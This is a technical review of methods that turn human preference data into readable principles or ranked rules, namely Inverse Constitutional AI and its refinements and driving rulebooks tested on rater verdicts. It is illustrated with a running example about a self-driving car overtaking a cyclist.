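A language model can turn a database of human choices into a short list of readable principles, but the list alone is not a set of requirements. In a test across 18 combinations of data and models, such lists matched about 65% of people's choices on unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The decisions also depended on who or what applied the list, because the principles often conflicted and the lists had no rule for settling conflicts.

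Still, a language model can propose criteria that nobody listed, whereas the reward trees for fast jets could test only quantities that the researchers had chosen. Suppose raters disliked cars that followed the bicycle closely before passing. A model that read descriptions of the clips might write that down as a criterion, even if no engineer had thought of measuring it.

### From choices to a constitution

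In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) starts from existing judgements and searches for principles that would explain them.

In an early attempt, Kostolansky (2024) grouped similar preference pairs and had a language model write a principle for each group, as described in the MIT thesis *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The attempt failed because the groups followed the topics of the conversations rather than the reasons for the choices. On driving data, the same method might produce one group for roundabouts and another for night driving.

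Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a separate work with the same title, had the model propose principles first and grouped those. They define the task as finding the constitution $c$ that solves

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original human choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the constitution $c$, and $n$ for the largest allowed number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Because $M$ is part of the formula, the score depends on both the constitution and the model.

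Their algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair and the human choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it. For overtakes A and B, it might write "select the overtake that leaves the cyclist more room" and "select the overtake that waits for oncoming traffic".
2. **Cluster.** A second model converts each principle into a list of numbers, so that principles with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups them.
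3. **Subsample.** The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first option, the second option or "not relevant".
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

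The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, performance fell on every data set and was no better than guessing on preferences opposed to the model's own.

The filter is also the most worrying step for safety, because it can remove principles that are rare but accurate. A principle about blind bends that applies to 10 pairs in 1,000 and is right every time has a net score of 10, compared with 120 for a principle that applies to 400 pairs and is right on 260. The 10% threshold removes the blind-bend principle before the ranking starts. A developer can lower the threshold, but rare principles are also the most likely to fit the data by accident.

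### Tests on reversed preferences

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on artificial data whose rules they knew. Each of the three data sets had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The neutral set used rules on which neither people nor models have strong views, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The ordinary set rewarded truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the reversed set flipped those choices. The constitutions often came close to the original rules. They clearly improved agreement on the neutral and reversed sets, and agreement stayed high on the ordinary set, where there was little room to improve.

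In any test of this kind, a model given a useless constitution can still reproduce most of the choices, because language models already share many common human preferences. The reversed set avoids this problem, since a model that follows a constitution against the preferences it already has must be getting the information from the text.

The researchers tried the same idea on human judgements from AlpacaEval, using a collection of 648 pairs of chatbot answers. They reversed every label, extracted a constitution from 324 pairs and tested it on the other 324. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 61% of the time with the constitution and 34% without it, so the principles did contain information about the choices. In a smaller version of the test, an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than guessing with the same constitutions, so the results also depend on the model's ability to apply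 them.

Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed labels, which means it agreed with 66% of the original ones. Adding a constitution left its agreement with the original labels roughly unchanged. A general-purpose model presumably already knows that cyclists like more room. A developer who reports that a list of driving principles reproduces 66% of the raters' choices should therefore also report the same model's agreement without the list.

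Findeis and colleagues caution that a constitution shows which principles correlate with the raters' choices, not which ones the raters used, and that several different constitutions may fit equally well. Some of their constitutions for AlpacaEval recommended verbose or redundant answers. Few raters can have intended this, but it is useful to know that the data favour such answers.

### Who applies the list?

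Two of ICAI's inventors later co-wrote the most detailed criticism of it, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). It divides the work into three roles. The discoverer is the model that proposes principles. The annotator applies each principle separately to each pair and records a vote, or "not applicable". The executor turns the list of principles into one decision.

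In ICAI the executor is usually a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks an option. It can give one principle more weight than another, interpret a vague phrase or add a criterion of its own, and none of this appears in the constitution. A simple formula can pick the option instead. A majority vote counts the annotator's votes, while a priority vote follows the applicable principle with the highest accuracy on the training pairs.

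The choice of executor can decide how close a car passes to a cyclist. Suppose the cyclist component has two candidate paths on a narrow road with a car approaching. The wide path leaves the cyclist 1.8 metres and crosses the centre line by 1.2 metres. The narrow path leaves her 0.9 metres and crosses the line by 0.3 metres. An invented constitution has three principles:

| Principle | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote |
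|---|---|---|
| Select the overtake that leaves the cyclist more room | 80% | Wide |
| Select the overtake that stays further from oncoming traffic | 75% | Narrow |
| Select the overtake that crosses the centre line less | 70% | Narrow |

An executor that uses the priority vote follows the first principle and takes the wide path, while one that uses the majority vote takes the narrow path by two votes to one. Both have applied the same text correctly.

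The second and third principles express nearly the same worry about oncoming traffic, but the clustering step failed to merge them, so the majority vote counts that worry twice. If an editor deleted the third principle as redundant, the vote would be tied at one each. Clifford and colleagues' majority vote breaks ties in favour of whichever option comes first, so the order of the paths in a file would then determine how much room the cyclist gets.

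### How often executors disagree

Clifford and colleagues measured this effect on three collections of chatbot preferences: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used six language models with each collection, for a total of 18 configurations, and constitutions of 30 principles. They also tested ICAI+, their refined method for finding principles. The table shows the average reconstruction accuracy on unseen pairs.

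| Executor | ICAI principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The language model and the majority vote chose the same answer on 73.4% of pairs with ICAI principles and 78.4% with ICAI+ principles. The 95% margins of error are about 4 percentage points for these agreement figures and 2 to 3 for most of the accuracies.

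Together, the two sets of figures show how little of the human judgement the text itself determines. When the two executors disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the human choice. The averages therefore imply that, with ICAI principles, both executors were right on about 49% of pairs, only the language model on 15%, only the majority vote on 11%, and neither on 24%. With ICAI+ principles, both were right on about 54% of pairs. Refinement made the executors agree more often, but the share of pairs that both got wrong stayed at about 24%.

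ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs. In most configurations it discards principles with an accuracy below 55%, and it has the discoverer rewrite those between 55% and 65% after showing it pairs on which the principle succeeded and failed. Many of the resulting principles contain exceptions. Under one of them, a response should give concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity". Such an exception resolves one particular conflict within the principle itself, which probably helps explain why the executors agreed more often.

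The unrefined principles were often too narrow to be useful. In one configuration, at least half of the 30 chosen principles applied to no more than 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520. The principles were right 88% of the time on average on the training pairs, but only 59% on unseen pairs. Such a list partly records individual cases as general rules. An engineer who lowered the threshold to keep the principle about blind bends would have to check every rare principle for the same fault.

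### Why a small tree turns votes into a ranking

The single decision tree did worst in both columns, although a tree can in theory represent any way of combining votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that the number of leaves a tree needs to reproduce a majority vote grows exponentially with the number of principles, which may explain this result.

When an odd number $d$ of principles each vote for the wide or the narrow path, a leaf that outputs "wide" is safe only if the tests leading to it have found $(d+1)/2$ votes for wide. With fewer, the unchecked votes could all go to narrow and reverse the result. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes therefore remain unchecked at a "wide" leaf, so it covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ combinations of votes. Wide wins in half of all combinations, or $2^{d-1}$, so there must be at least $2^{d-1}/2^{(d-1)/2} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$ "wide" leaves.

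The minimum is 4 leaves for five principles and 16,384 for 29. A priority vote needs only $2d+1$ leaves for $d$ principles, or 59 for 29, because the tree goes down the ranking and stops at the first principle that applies.

A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to look like a ranking, whatever produced the data. With ICAI+ principles, the fitted trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs and with the majority vote on 83.7%. Suppose the cyclist component adds up many small considerations, none of which dominates. A small tree fitted to its decisions could make it look as if the gap to the cyclist always comes first, and an assessor might mistake this for a real safety priority.

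The lemma is an argument only against writing majority voting as a tree. The rule itself, "Count the votes and take the path with more", is readable, and it was nearly as accurate as the language model once the principles had improved.

### Models read the same sentence differently

Disagreement comes from the annotators as well as the executor. Clifford and colleagues had all six models annotate using the same principles. For ICAI principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both thought it applied, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time. Refining the principles (ICAI+) barely changed how consistently models voted, at 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell slightly, to 80.9%. (The paper's introduction gives the 73.0% figure for ICAI, but its detailed results show that it belongs to ICAI+.)

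Some of this is unreliability. When one model judged the same principles again, it repeated its vote only 80.5% of the time, even with sampling randomness set to zero. The remaining gap of about 8 percentage points suggests that models also differ in how they understand the words.

The list of principles also depends on which model writes it. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced constitutions with almost identical reconstruction accuracy, 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's constitution favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern or stayed in character, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. The ambiguity of preference data therefore carries over to written principles.

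The models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of December 2026, and stronger ones might write better principles. But using a stronger model to apply the principles could also raise the score even if the principles were no better, because it is better at guessing what people want in cases they don't cover. Accuracy under a language-model judge can therefore rise while the written principles account for less of it.

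### Rules as a reward

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, use extracted rules to train a chatbot. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, first explains step by step why the preferred answer in a pair is better. It then extracts rules from its own reasoning and merges duplicates, which cuts the collection to 1–2% of its original size. A smaller model checks each new answer against each rule and gives it 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The rule-based reward is the average over all $K$ rules:

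$$r_{\text{rules}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

These rules are closer to requirements than ICAI's principles, because an answer can pass or fail a rule without being compared with another answer. Averaging the results undermines this advantage. If one of 20 driving rules forbids passing within 1 metre of a cyclist, a path that breaks only that rule scores 0.95. A path that keeps its distance but breaks two comfort rules scores 0.90, so training would favour the dangerous path.

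Wang and Xiong rescale this average and add it to the score of an ordinary neural reward model, so part of the criteria stays unreadable. In a length-corrected comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, their chatbot won 21.6% of the time, against 16.8% for the best chatbot trained without the rules. However, the researchers had also told the checking model to pass only concise answers. Without that instruction the figure was 16.5%, so on this measure the gain depended on a criterion people had added by hand.

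Wang and Xiong also ran the checking model 100 times on the same answers and rules, this time with randomness switched on. On average, it gave its more frequent verdict in 83.6% of runs for one set of rules and 82.5% for the other. They consider this highly consistent. It may be enough for training a chatbot, but no assessor would accept a car test procedure that reversed its verdict in about one run out of six.

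### Finding the criteria before naming them

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller part. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that SARM uses to break a score into features, learns 32 features that describe the numerical difference between the two answers in a pair. About four features are active for any pair. A language model looks at five strong examples of each feature and writes a description. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any description that doesn't match the feature's values on those pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes the probability that people choose an answer, controlling for length.

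The regression gives every feature a weight, which makes the trade-offs between features explicit. If room for the cyclist had a weight of 0.8 and distance from oncoming traffic a weight of 1.1, an engineer could calculate which path scores higher and dispute the weights.

The readable features predict preferences somewhat less well than a neural reward model. Movva and colleagues measure this with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across their data sets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. For one data set, the researchers could also compare the features with reasons the raters had written down. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

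The method also separates what a data set can measure from what the raters preferred. A developer needs only the pairs to find out what the data set can measure, so this can be done before paying any raters. In the cyclist database, the wider pass was always the slower one, so the autoencoder would probably find a single feature for "wider and slower". An engineer who saw that description would know that the clips can't separate the two criteria and could add pairs in which the wider pass is the faster one.

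Two of the findings show why nobody should copy such features straight into a specification. In Chatbot Arena, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the refused requests were often harmful. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. According to Movva and colleagues, ICAI had missed this preference against refusals. In another data set, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points because the topic was irrelevant to most of the questions. A rule against mentioning it would be wrong where it is relevant.

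### Better reasons, same gap

Other researchers have tried to improve the principles by collecting better reasons. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play several characters who debate why one option is better, then extracts principles from the debate. Both a language model and a decision tree serve as executors. Averaged over several kinds of creative task, the method predicted preferences better than ordinary ICAI-style principles, and language models preferred its constitutions. Debate may well bring out considerations that a single explanation misses, but the characters' reasons are still guesses about what the human rater was thinking.

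*Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives a constitution from reasons that people actually gave. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred this constitution to one from ICAI, but models trained on the two scored about the same on benchmarks. The researchers did notice that the model trained on the preferred constitution emphasised ethics and safety more in its answers. An approval authority should be wary of these results, because readers can find a document persuasive even if it makes no measurable difference to the system.

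*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) improved on the original ICAI algorithm in every setting it tested, but found that very subtle differences between the options were still a significant challenge. Differences of 20 centimetres or half a second between overtakes are likely to be that subtle.

### From text to traffic

All the measured results above come from preferences about text. None of these studies tested driving, robots or medical devices, so the figures of 65% and 73% are not estimates for the cyclist component.

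The closest work on driving takes its principles from books. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model extracted keywords from 131 Confucian classics. The researchers ranked the keywords by how often the model had identified them and obtained 40 candidates. By hand, they merged similar terms and removed those with little relevance to driving, which left ten principles, including wisdom, righteousness and respect. They acknowledge that these principles are high-level and don't prescribe driving actions, and they attach example cases to link them to scenes. The work shows that a driving system can use such a list, but it doesn't address whether a list can describe criteria learned from raters.

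Driving should be easier than text in one respect, because gaps and speeds can be measured. If the engineers define each principle in terms of these quantities, a formula can replace the annotator, and most of the disagreements about meaning disappear. A language model would still be useful for proposing the principles.

The principles would still conflict. Suppose a test engineer recreates the narrow road on a track and the car takes the wide path. This follows the principle about room for the cyclist but violates the one about oncoming traffic. The engineer can't record a pass or a fail, because the document doesn't determine what the car should have done. Without a rule for resolving conflicts, the list is therefore not yet verifiable, however clear each principle is. Officially designating a language model to apply the principles would fill this gap only formally, because the assessor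 would then have to approve a second unreadable network, including its exact version and prompt.

People have to supply the missing rule, for example by ranking or weighting the principles. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point towards methods that ask people about their priorities directly instead of inferring them from choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes defining principles through decided cases, as courts do, including cases in which several principles apply. The proposal still needs experiments, but it would suit the narrow-road example, where people who put the cyclist first and people who put oncoming traffic first might both decide that the car should wait behind her. None of the three principles in the invented constitution could produce that answer, because each only compares one overtake with another.

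Engineers can also use disagreement between executors to find the cases that need a decision. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging the examples whose outcome changes with the executor or annotator, so that people can revise the principles. For the cyclist component, the developer could run a majority vote and a priority vote on thousands of simulated overtakes and collect every scene where the two methods produce different paths. The hazard analysts could then start with the scenes where one path leads towards an oncoming car.

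## Can driving preferences be written as a ranked list of rules?

A ranked list of rules can reproduce most human judgements about driving, at least in simple simulated traffic. In the most direct test, experts ranked 14 rules without seeing any preference data. Their ranking, with a small decision tree for cases the ranking didn't decide, matched 78.4% of the pooled verdicts of 65 raters, compared with 82.3% for the best machine-learning model. A ranking settles conflicts between rules, which a plain list of principles can't do. But it does so very strictly, and in one case every rater rejected the result.

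### How a rulebook compares two paths

Engineers at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, call a ranking of driving rules a rulebook. Their paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), defines a rule as a formula that gives every possible course of events $x$ a violation score $r(x)$, where zero means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations.

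The scores are graded because a car sometimes can't obey every rule. If a speed rule only recorded whether the car had exceeded 45 km/h, slowing down afterwards would not improve the car's score. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

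The rulebook then gives the rules an order of priority. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the order can leave them unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ under this condition:

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, $x$ may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the rules form a single sequence, the first rule on which two outcomes differ determines their ranking, as in alphabetical order.

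Take the narrow road where the cyclist component had to choose between a wide and a narrow pass. This invented rulebook adds the option of staying behind her:

| Rule, highest priority first | Wide pass | Narrow pass | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the cyclist 1.5 m (metres short) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Keep to your own side (metres over the line) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
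| Avoid delay (seconds lost) | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The wide pass ranks above the narrow one because the cyclist rule has priority over the centre-line rule. If the two rules swapped places, the narrow pass would rank higher, and if neither rule had priority over the other, the rulebook would not rank one pass above the other. Under all three versions the car should stay behind the cyclist, because avoiding delay has the lowest priority.

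A drawback of strict priority is that no amount of delay can outweigh even a small violation of a higher rule. If passing a cyclist with enough room meant crossing ten centimetres into the opposite lane, this rulebook would keep the car behind the cyclist for an hour, even on an empty road.

### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues regard unranked rules as useful because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter for safety and leave the rest to manufacturers. The researchers also prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing preference in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one (for example as a weighted sum), and adding a new rule at the bottom. An assessor who had approved a rulebook could therefore review only the preferences that such an update adds.

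In one of their planning experiments, adding a single priority changed which vehicle the car hit. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the planner treated all collisions alike, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more distance for braking and reduced the impact speed. The researchers then made avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault a higher priority than avoiding collisions caused by others. With this change, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

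The second order protects the operator from blame but results in a harder impact. Someone may be able to justify that, but it isn't a technical question. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities about safety and liability should come from national and global regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

### 65 raters and 14 rules

Motional, another developer of driverless cars, tested a rulebook against human preferences. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. Raters watched two videos of the same scenario and picked the one that showed more reasonable driving. The 65 raters gave 40,560 verdicts on 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair. They came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and had to have more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and pass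 a test on easy pairs.

Subject-matter experts had written and ranked the 14 rules without seeing the verdicts. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranked first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road surface. Lower-ranked rules included keeping clear of pedestrians, yielding, driving on the correct side of the road, keeping clear of other vehicles, obeying the speed limit and staying in lane. The simulated car broke an average of four rules per drive, so most comparisons were between imperfect options.

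The researchers compared the rulebook with models trained on the verdicts. Each model received the differences between the two drives in the 14 violation scores. Logistic regression learns one weight for each rule and adds up the weighted differences, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry reward model with 14 weights. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and is too complex to read. The researchers combined the verdicts on each scenario into one score per drive and counted a prediction as correct if it favoured the drive with the higher score.

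| Model | Accuracy | Raters who did better than the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 61.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 70.5% |
| Expert rulebook with small tree | 78.4% | 75.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 76.5% |

The accuracies varied by about 2 to 4 percentage points between test runs, so the 0.7-point gap between the rulebook and logistic regression is too small to be meaningful. The rulebook alone left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the right against clearance on the left. It was right on 78.9% of the others. The small tree, at most four levels deep, decided the 118 pairs and was the only part of the combination that had learned from the verdicts.

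These results are good evidence that a short list of measurable rules can account for most pooled judgements in this setting. They are weaker evidence that such rules can be extracted, because even the random forest depended on experts to choose what to measure. For example, no model had to learn from the judgements that clearance from parked cars matters.

### How much raters disagree

Individual raters didn't match the pooled labels perfectly either. Among those who judged at least ten pairs, the median agreement was 84.1%. It would be easy to take this figure as a ceiling and conclude that the rulebook was less than six points from perfect. The breakdown by size of majority suggests otherwise:

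| Share of raters in the majority | Pairs | Random forest | Rulebook with small tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 180 | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | 146 | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | 325 | 75.7% | 72.4% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 268 | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 93.3% | 86.8% |

The raters were nearly split on the 180 pairs in the first row, so nobody can expect a model to do well on them. But the rulebook was also wrong on roughly 100 pairs (about 13%) in the last row, where more than nine in ten raters agreed. By this breakdown, over two fifths of its errors were on pairs where more than 80% of raters agreed. Differences of opinion can't explain those errors, so either a rule was wrong or missing, or the rules were in the wrong order.

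A developer can use the same breakdown to decide which priorities the data support. If raters split 55 to 45 on a conflict between two rules, the developer has no basis for ranking one above the other, no matter how many people vote.

### Hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle

The most important result for safety comes from a single pair of videos. The car hit a vehicle in one and a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user in the other. Of 34 raters, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable, but the logistic regression and the random forest both selected the video in which the car hit the person.

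A weighted sum can easily produce this result. Suppose the regression deducts 3 points per unit of severity for hitting a pedestrian and 2 for hitting a vehicle. The pedestrian has the higher weight, which seems reasonable, but a vehicle collision of severity 4 loses 8 points and a pedestrian collision of severity 2 loses only 6, so the model ranks hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome. These numbers are invented, but any model that adds up weighted scores allows such trade-offs. The rulebook doesn't, because it applies its highest rule first, and that settles the choice before the severity of the vehicle collision is considered.

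Average accuracy does not reveal this mistake, because a single pair out of 1,682 changes it by only 0.06 percentage points. The random forest, which made the mistake, had the highest reconstruction accuracy, so an assessor using that measure to select a model would have chosen it. Helou and colleagues mention giving collisions more weight in training as a possible remedy, but note that about 14% of the pairs already included a collision. Separately checking every pair that involves a collision would be more reliable than relying on adjusted weights.

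The rulebook's guarantee is also limited because it applies only to the violation scores, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors and its predictions of what others will do. A pedestrian the cameras miss adds nothing to the score. The order also ranks brushing against a pedestrian at walking pace as worse than a head-on crash with a full minibus, and the votes of 29 people about one scene don't justify that.

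### What the verdicts corrected

Helou and colleagues found specific faults in the experts' work by reading the pairs that the rulebook got wrong. In one pair, the car either changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians beside the road or stayed in its lane and passed closer to them. The rulebook favoured the lane change, but all 14 raters rejected it. The researchers concluded that the required distance might be too large.

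The distance rule for pedestrians on the road depended too little on speed. The rulebook gave a slow pass a worse violation score than a much faster one, although 33 of 34 raters preferred the slow pass. A pair at a pedestrian crossing showed that no rule required the car to give way there, though the raters were more divided, 13 to 7. The rulebook also lacked rules about comfort.

These corrections are leads for the hazard analysis, and a developer should be careful about copying them into requirements. A distance threshold that fits the verdicts marks where raters start to care more about something else, such as a pointless lane change. It may be shorter than the distance a pedestrian needs if she stumbles into the road. Helou and colleagues also warn that simulated videos make speed hard to judge and that theirs didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened. Adding the missing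 crossing rule could also reverse verdicts that an assessor had already accepted, because the rule belongs well above the bottom of the order and adding it there isn't one of the three safe changes.

Another pair of videos showed a problem with strict priority itself. In one, the car came far too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The first ranked higher under the rulebook because the correct-side rule has higher priority, but all 14 raters chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a higher-ranked rule when its violation is below a threshold learned from data.

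The wording of such an exception matters. Suppose the rulebook ignores differences of less than 0.3 metres in how far two paths cross the centre line, and then prefers the wider gap to the cyclist. It has to choose between three paths:

| Path | Over the centre line | Gap to the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 m | 0.9 m |
| Q | 0.2 m | 1.2 m |
| R | 0.4 m | 1.5 m |

Q beats P and R beats Q because, in each pair, the difference in how far the paths cross the line is too small to count, so the path with the wider gap wins. But P beats R because their difference of 0.4 metres does count, so the car has no best path. If the rule instead allows every path up to 0.3 metres over the line and scores only the excess, P and Q both comply and R breaks the rule by 0.1 metres. Q then wins because its gap is wider than P's. An engineer should therefore put the tolerance in the rule itself and keep the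 comparison strict.

### Too many orders to try

If data can correct individual rules, an algorithm might also find their order. Fourteen rules form $14 \times 13 / 2 = 91$ pairs. In each pair, either rule can outrank the other, or the two can be left unranked. These three options per pair give up to $3^{91}$ combinations, or about $2.6 \times 10^{43}$.

Most of these combinations contradict themselves, for example by placing A above B, B above C and C above A. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ consistent orders if ties are allowed (*A000798*) and about $9.8 \times 10^{22}$ if they are not (*A001035*). A computer that tested a million orders per second would need 3.7 billion years for the larger number. If every rule had its own place in a single sequence, there would be only $14!$ orders, about 87 billion, and the same computer would finish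 in about a day.

Ranking becomes harder as rulebooks grow. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software and estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas, in *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, used software to extract 709 rules, such as slowing down in a severe dust storm, from American and Australian driver handbooks. This saves writing the rules by hand, but the rules are not ranked, and they form 250,986 pairs.

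Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) reduced the search in *ScenicRules* by ranking groups of rules. They sorted 19 rules, many written in a formal logic for quantities that change over time, into seven groups, including safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. They tested five of the groups on the Reasonable Crowd data, where an order chosen in advance matched 80.9% of the pooled verdicts. Adjusting the rules' thresholds raised this to 81.8%. Some of the improvement over the 2021 rulebook may reflect lessons from that study, since the new rules draw on it and the two papers share an author.

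Chang and colleagues then used an algorithm to choose a separate order for each scenario. It started from the default and swapped two groups whenever this improved agreement with the verdicts, always keeping the safety-critical group on top. The other four groups can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the researchers also tried them all. The algorithm's orders did as well as the best of the 24, with an agreement of 86.0%.

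They take this as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the number suggests. Each scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, and the default was one of the 24 candidate orders, so picking the best order for those pairs could not have lowered the agreement. The result doesn't show that the chosen orders would predict new verdicts.

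One scenario also shows how a fitted order can mislead. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default order favours swerving away from them, but most raters wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached it. The algorithm matched the raters by ranking predictable behaviour above the group of rules that includes keeping a distance. In another scene, that order could lead the car to drive close to someone who had not moved. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause, which would correct the rule without changing its priority.

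Small changes to a rule's formula also changed the reasons for verdicts. One version classified other vehicles as in front, left or right based on the direction the car was facing instead of the path it was about to take. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.6% and only 23 preferences changed, but a different rule decided the outcome in 251 cases. An assessor who traces a decision to a rule needs the exact formula, because two formulas with the same name and nearly the same accuracy can give different explanations.

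To order 14 rules in a single sequence, a developer only needs to compare the 13 pairs of neighbouring rules, because these determine the order of every other pair. Experts could propose the sequence, and raters could judge scenes where each pair of neighbouring rules conflicts, with both small and large violations. The small violations would show where strict priority fails, as it did on the centre line.

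### Newer data

The Reasonable Crowd covers sunny weather on two simple maps. Its scenarios have no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so none of its 40,560 verdicts is about overtaking a cyclist. Other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car.

Newer data sets are more realistic but have other weaknesses. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,730 pairs from recorded real traffic, each with the human driver's path and an alternative. They looked for scenes where a widely used scoring formula was likely to misjudge the human driver, and the formula matched the human verdict on only 41.4% of the 1,166 test pairs. One of the formula's rules records a full violation when the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if the driver moved over to pass a stopped vehicle. Censi and colleagues advised against this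 kind of all-or-nothing rule.

Song and colleagues trained a model that handles images and text to judge the pairs, and its accuracy was 76.0%. Always choosing the human driver's path would have scored 78.2%, because that path was preferred in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs. The model also changed its answer in 18% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. One person, the paper's main author, judged the whole test set, and the training labels all came from automatic methods, so the data contain no measure of disagreement between raters.

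*DriveJudge* (2026) uses a similar model to read the scene and select which rule-based checks apply. The checks stay readable, but a network chooses between them. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) learns both the structure of the rules and their thresholds, such as when a car may exceed the speed limit to overtake safely, but it learns from recorded driving in which nobody has compared two options. For *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of paths in seven scenarios to test a hand-written ranking, which is too small a sample to establish an order of priority. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data from Li Auto that cover 4,489 clips but label aggressive driving.

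Waymo's collection of rare events includes cyclists. Xu and colleagues released the raters' scores for 479 segments with three paths each, which gives at most 1,437 pairs of paths to compare across 11 types of scenario. But the raters added up deductions, so several minor faults could lower a score as much as a safety fault. The scoring scheme therefore had no strict order of priorities that a ranked list of rules could recover.

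## What if the safety rules are written first and only the trade-offs are learned?

Engineers can write the safety limits and let human preferences decide only between paths that respect them. Each limit can then be a proper requirement derived from a hazard, and no learned preference can rank a path that breaks the limits above one that respects them. The limits also don't need to be extracted from learned behaviour, because they are already written down. But the engineers may have left something out, and the learned trade-offs within the limits can still affect safety.

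### Measuring how well a path keeps a rule

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. The simplest statement compares a measurement with a threshold, such as $d \ge 1.5$ for a gap of at least 1.5 metres. "Not", "and" and "or" combine such statements, and three operators add time:

- **Always**, $\square_{[a,b]}$: the statement holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now.
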